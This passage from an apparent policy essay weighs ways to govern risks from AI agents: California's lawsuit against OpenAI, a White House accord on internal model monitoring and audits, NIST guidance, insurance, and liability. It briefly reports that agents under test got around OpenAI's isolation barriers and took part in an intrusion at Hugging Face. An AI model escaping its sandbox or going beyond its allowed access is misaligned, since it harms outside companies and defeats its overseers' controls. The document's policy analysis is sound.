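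California also wants penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). If the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, the total would be $400,000. If it counted every customer who saw a misleading statement, the total could be far higher. A court order on how OpenAI isolates its tests might matter more than the penalties.

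OpenAI replied that California was singling it out over a problem that every major AI company had identified. It pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published and the safeguards it had strengthened. Anthropic's disclosures support the claim that the problem is common, but a common problem can still be unlawful. The court has not yet decided whether the allegations are true, and no one knows whether a nuisance claim will succeed against software tests.

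Since January 2026, a California law on advanced AI models has also required large developers to report critical safety incidents, which it defines mostly in terms of deaths, injuries and catastrophic risk. An incident can seriously harm another company without meeting that definition. According to KQED, the Hugging Face break-in fell outside the law.

#### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Microsoft, which sells Copilot through GitHub, did not sign. Basu (2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*) summed up part of the terms as "police yourselves".

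The accord originally had no deadlines. The White House announced some in early December, and Stan (2026) lists them in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

| Date | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up a team of its own staff to watch for safety problems in its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical controls |
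| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene an independent committee of its board to check compliance |

The accord sets no date by which the auditor must finish, so a company can meet the auditor deadline by signing a contract. Each company also sets its own minimum standards. But unlike a product certificate, the accord covers how companies monitor and control their models internally, so it could apply to the tests that caused the 2026 incidents.

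Auditors have asked for stricter rules. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a loophole in the accord and asks who will audit the auditors. Her audit firm sells AI assessments and was among those that complained about cheap SOC 2 reports. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), by another auditor, argues that careful firms need protection from careless ones that undercut them. Both auditors would benefit from rules that exclude cheaper rivals, but the history of the Common Criteria and SOC 2 suggests that their concerns are reasonable.

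#### Congress and NIST

Two bills from 2025 show how far apart members of Congress have been on AI liability. The AI LEAD Act, from Senators Durbin and Hawley, aims to make developers more careful. It would treat AI systems as products and let people sue developers in federal court for unsafe designs or inadequate warnings. Senator Lummis's RISE Act would protect developers from some lawsuits when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their tools, as long as the developers publish certain information about their models.

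The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has done more detailed work on agents, but its guidance is not binding. In January 2025, its researchers reported that new attacks raised the success rate against one agent from 11% to 81%. In August 2025, NIST proposed adapting its standard catalogue of security controls to AI, with separate versions for single agents and groups of agents. In January 2026, its AI centre asked the public how to secure agents and measure their security.

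Such guidance can matter later if customers write it into contracts or courts use it to decide what a careful company would have done. Its value depends partly on the centre's independence. In November PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that staff at the centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, had been reporting informally to a White House office.

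### Do insurers price agent risk or exclude it?

In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to exclude some AI risks from their policies. AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusions. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, offered them optional exclusions for generative AI from January 2026. These apply to general liability policies, which cover a business against claims for injury or damage to other people.

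In 2025 Armilla began selling insurance against losses from faulty AI systems, backed by underwriters at Lloyd's of London. Another start-up, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, combined insurance for AI agents with a security standard and an audit. This could make the audit more serious, because whoever pays the claims has a reason to look for real weaknesses, while an ordinary auditor earns the same fee whether or not somebody later hacks the client.

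Insurers could encourage better protection by charging better-protected companies less. In a hypothetical example, a company with 100 developers pays $50,000 a year to insure against damage by its AI agents, and its insurer offers 20% off if the company makes sandboxing compulsory. The company would save $100 per developer a year, which its finance department could easily compare with the inconvenience of blocked commands. But there is little public evidence that insurers base prices on agent settings, and they have only a few years of claims from which to calculate such prices.

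Agents also worsen the problem of connected risks. Thousands of companies may use the same model, so one new attack could work against many of them on the same day. An insurer can cope with 1,000 claims of $100,000 spread over ten years more easily than with $100 million of claims in a single week, so exclusions and low limits are a reasonable response.

The largest AI companies have had trouble buying enough insurance. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had obtained up to $300 million in coverage for new AI risks, though one person disputed that figure. It also reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had considered setting aside investors' money for possible claims.

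Insurance doesn't create a duty to pay outsiders. If the law doesn't require a company to compensate outsiders it harms, its insurer has nothing to pay and no reason to demand a safer agent.

### Choosing among the tools

Required defaults, incident reports, liability and audits deal with different market failures, so a government that relies on only one will leave some harm unaddressed.

| Tool | Failure it mainly addresses | How it can go wrong |
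|---|---|---|
| Required defaults | Harm to outsiders, and users who never change a setting | The rule preserves an outdated protection, or users turn it off |
| Incident reporting | Buyers and officials who don't know what has failed | Companies define incidents narrowly or stop looking |
| Liability | Harm to outsiders | Victims can't prove their case, or the company can't pay |
| Audits | Buyers who can't check a vendor's claims | Vendors choose lenient auditors and narrow questions |

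Required defaults take effect before an accident happens, but officials have to know which default is best. A government that regulated coding agents in early 2025 might well have required approval prompts before every risky command. Anthropic's later experiment with dangerous commands suggests that a classifier would have been much better. A rule that specifies results, like the Cyber Resilience Act's, lets vendors adopt better designs. But compliance is easier to dispute, and a vendor may satisfy the rule on paper with a weak sandbox that permits every network address.

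Incident reporting requires less foresight from officials, but companies can suffer for being honest. Anthropic's cases involving government sites prompted a White House directive to AI companies, and California's complaint cites OpenAI's published reports. METR wrote that, while drafting its account of the Hugging Face attack, it had kept in mind that harsh treatment might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again. METR stood by its conclusions. It had refused payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth roughly $400,000, and OpenAI could remove confidential information.

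A legal duty to report would reduce this disadvantage, since rivals would have to disclose their incidents too. It would work better if the penalty for hiding an incident were much larger than the penalty for having one. In American aviation, pilots who report their own unintentional mistakes can avoid some penalties. A similar scheme for AI companies could exclude reckless conduct and preserve victims' right to compensation.

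Liability makes a vendor consider harm to strangers, and it covers internal tests as easily as products. It works best when one victim suffers a large, traceable loss, as Hugging Face did. It works badly for 100,000 people who each lose five minutes, or for a company that can't tell whose agent attacked it. Even Hugging Face didn't know which model was behind the intrusion when it published its first account. Liability is also limited by what the responsible company owns. A start-up with $5 million can lose at most $5 million, even if its agent causes $50 million of damage. A government could require such companies to carry insurance, if insurers were willing to sell it.

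Audits can examine practices that customers and victims don't see, such as how a company isolates its tests. The White House accord could be useful for this reason, but the company still chooses and pays its auditor. A regulator could instead assign auditors or recheck a random sample of their work. Auditors would also need to try to break the isolation themselves, since 1,200 agents got around barriers that OpenAI presumably thought were adequate.
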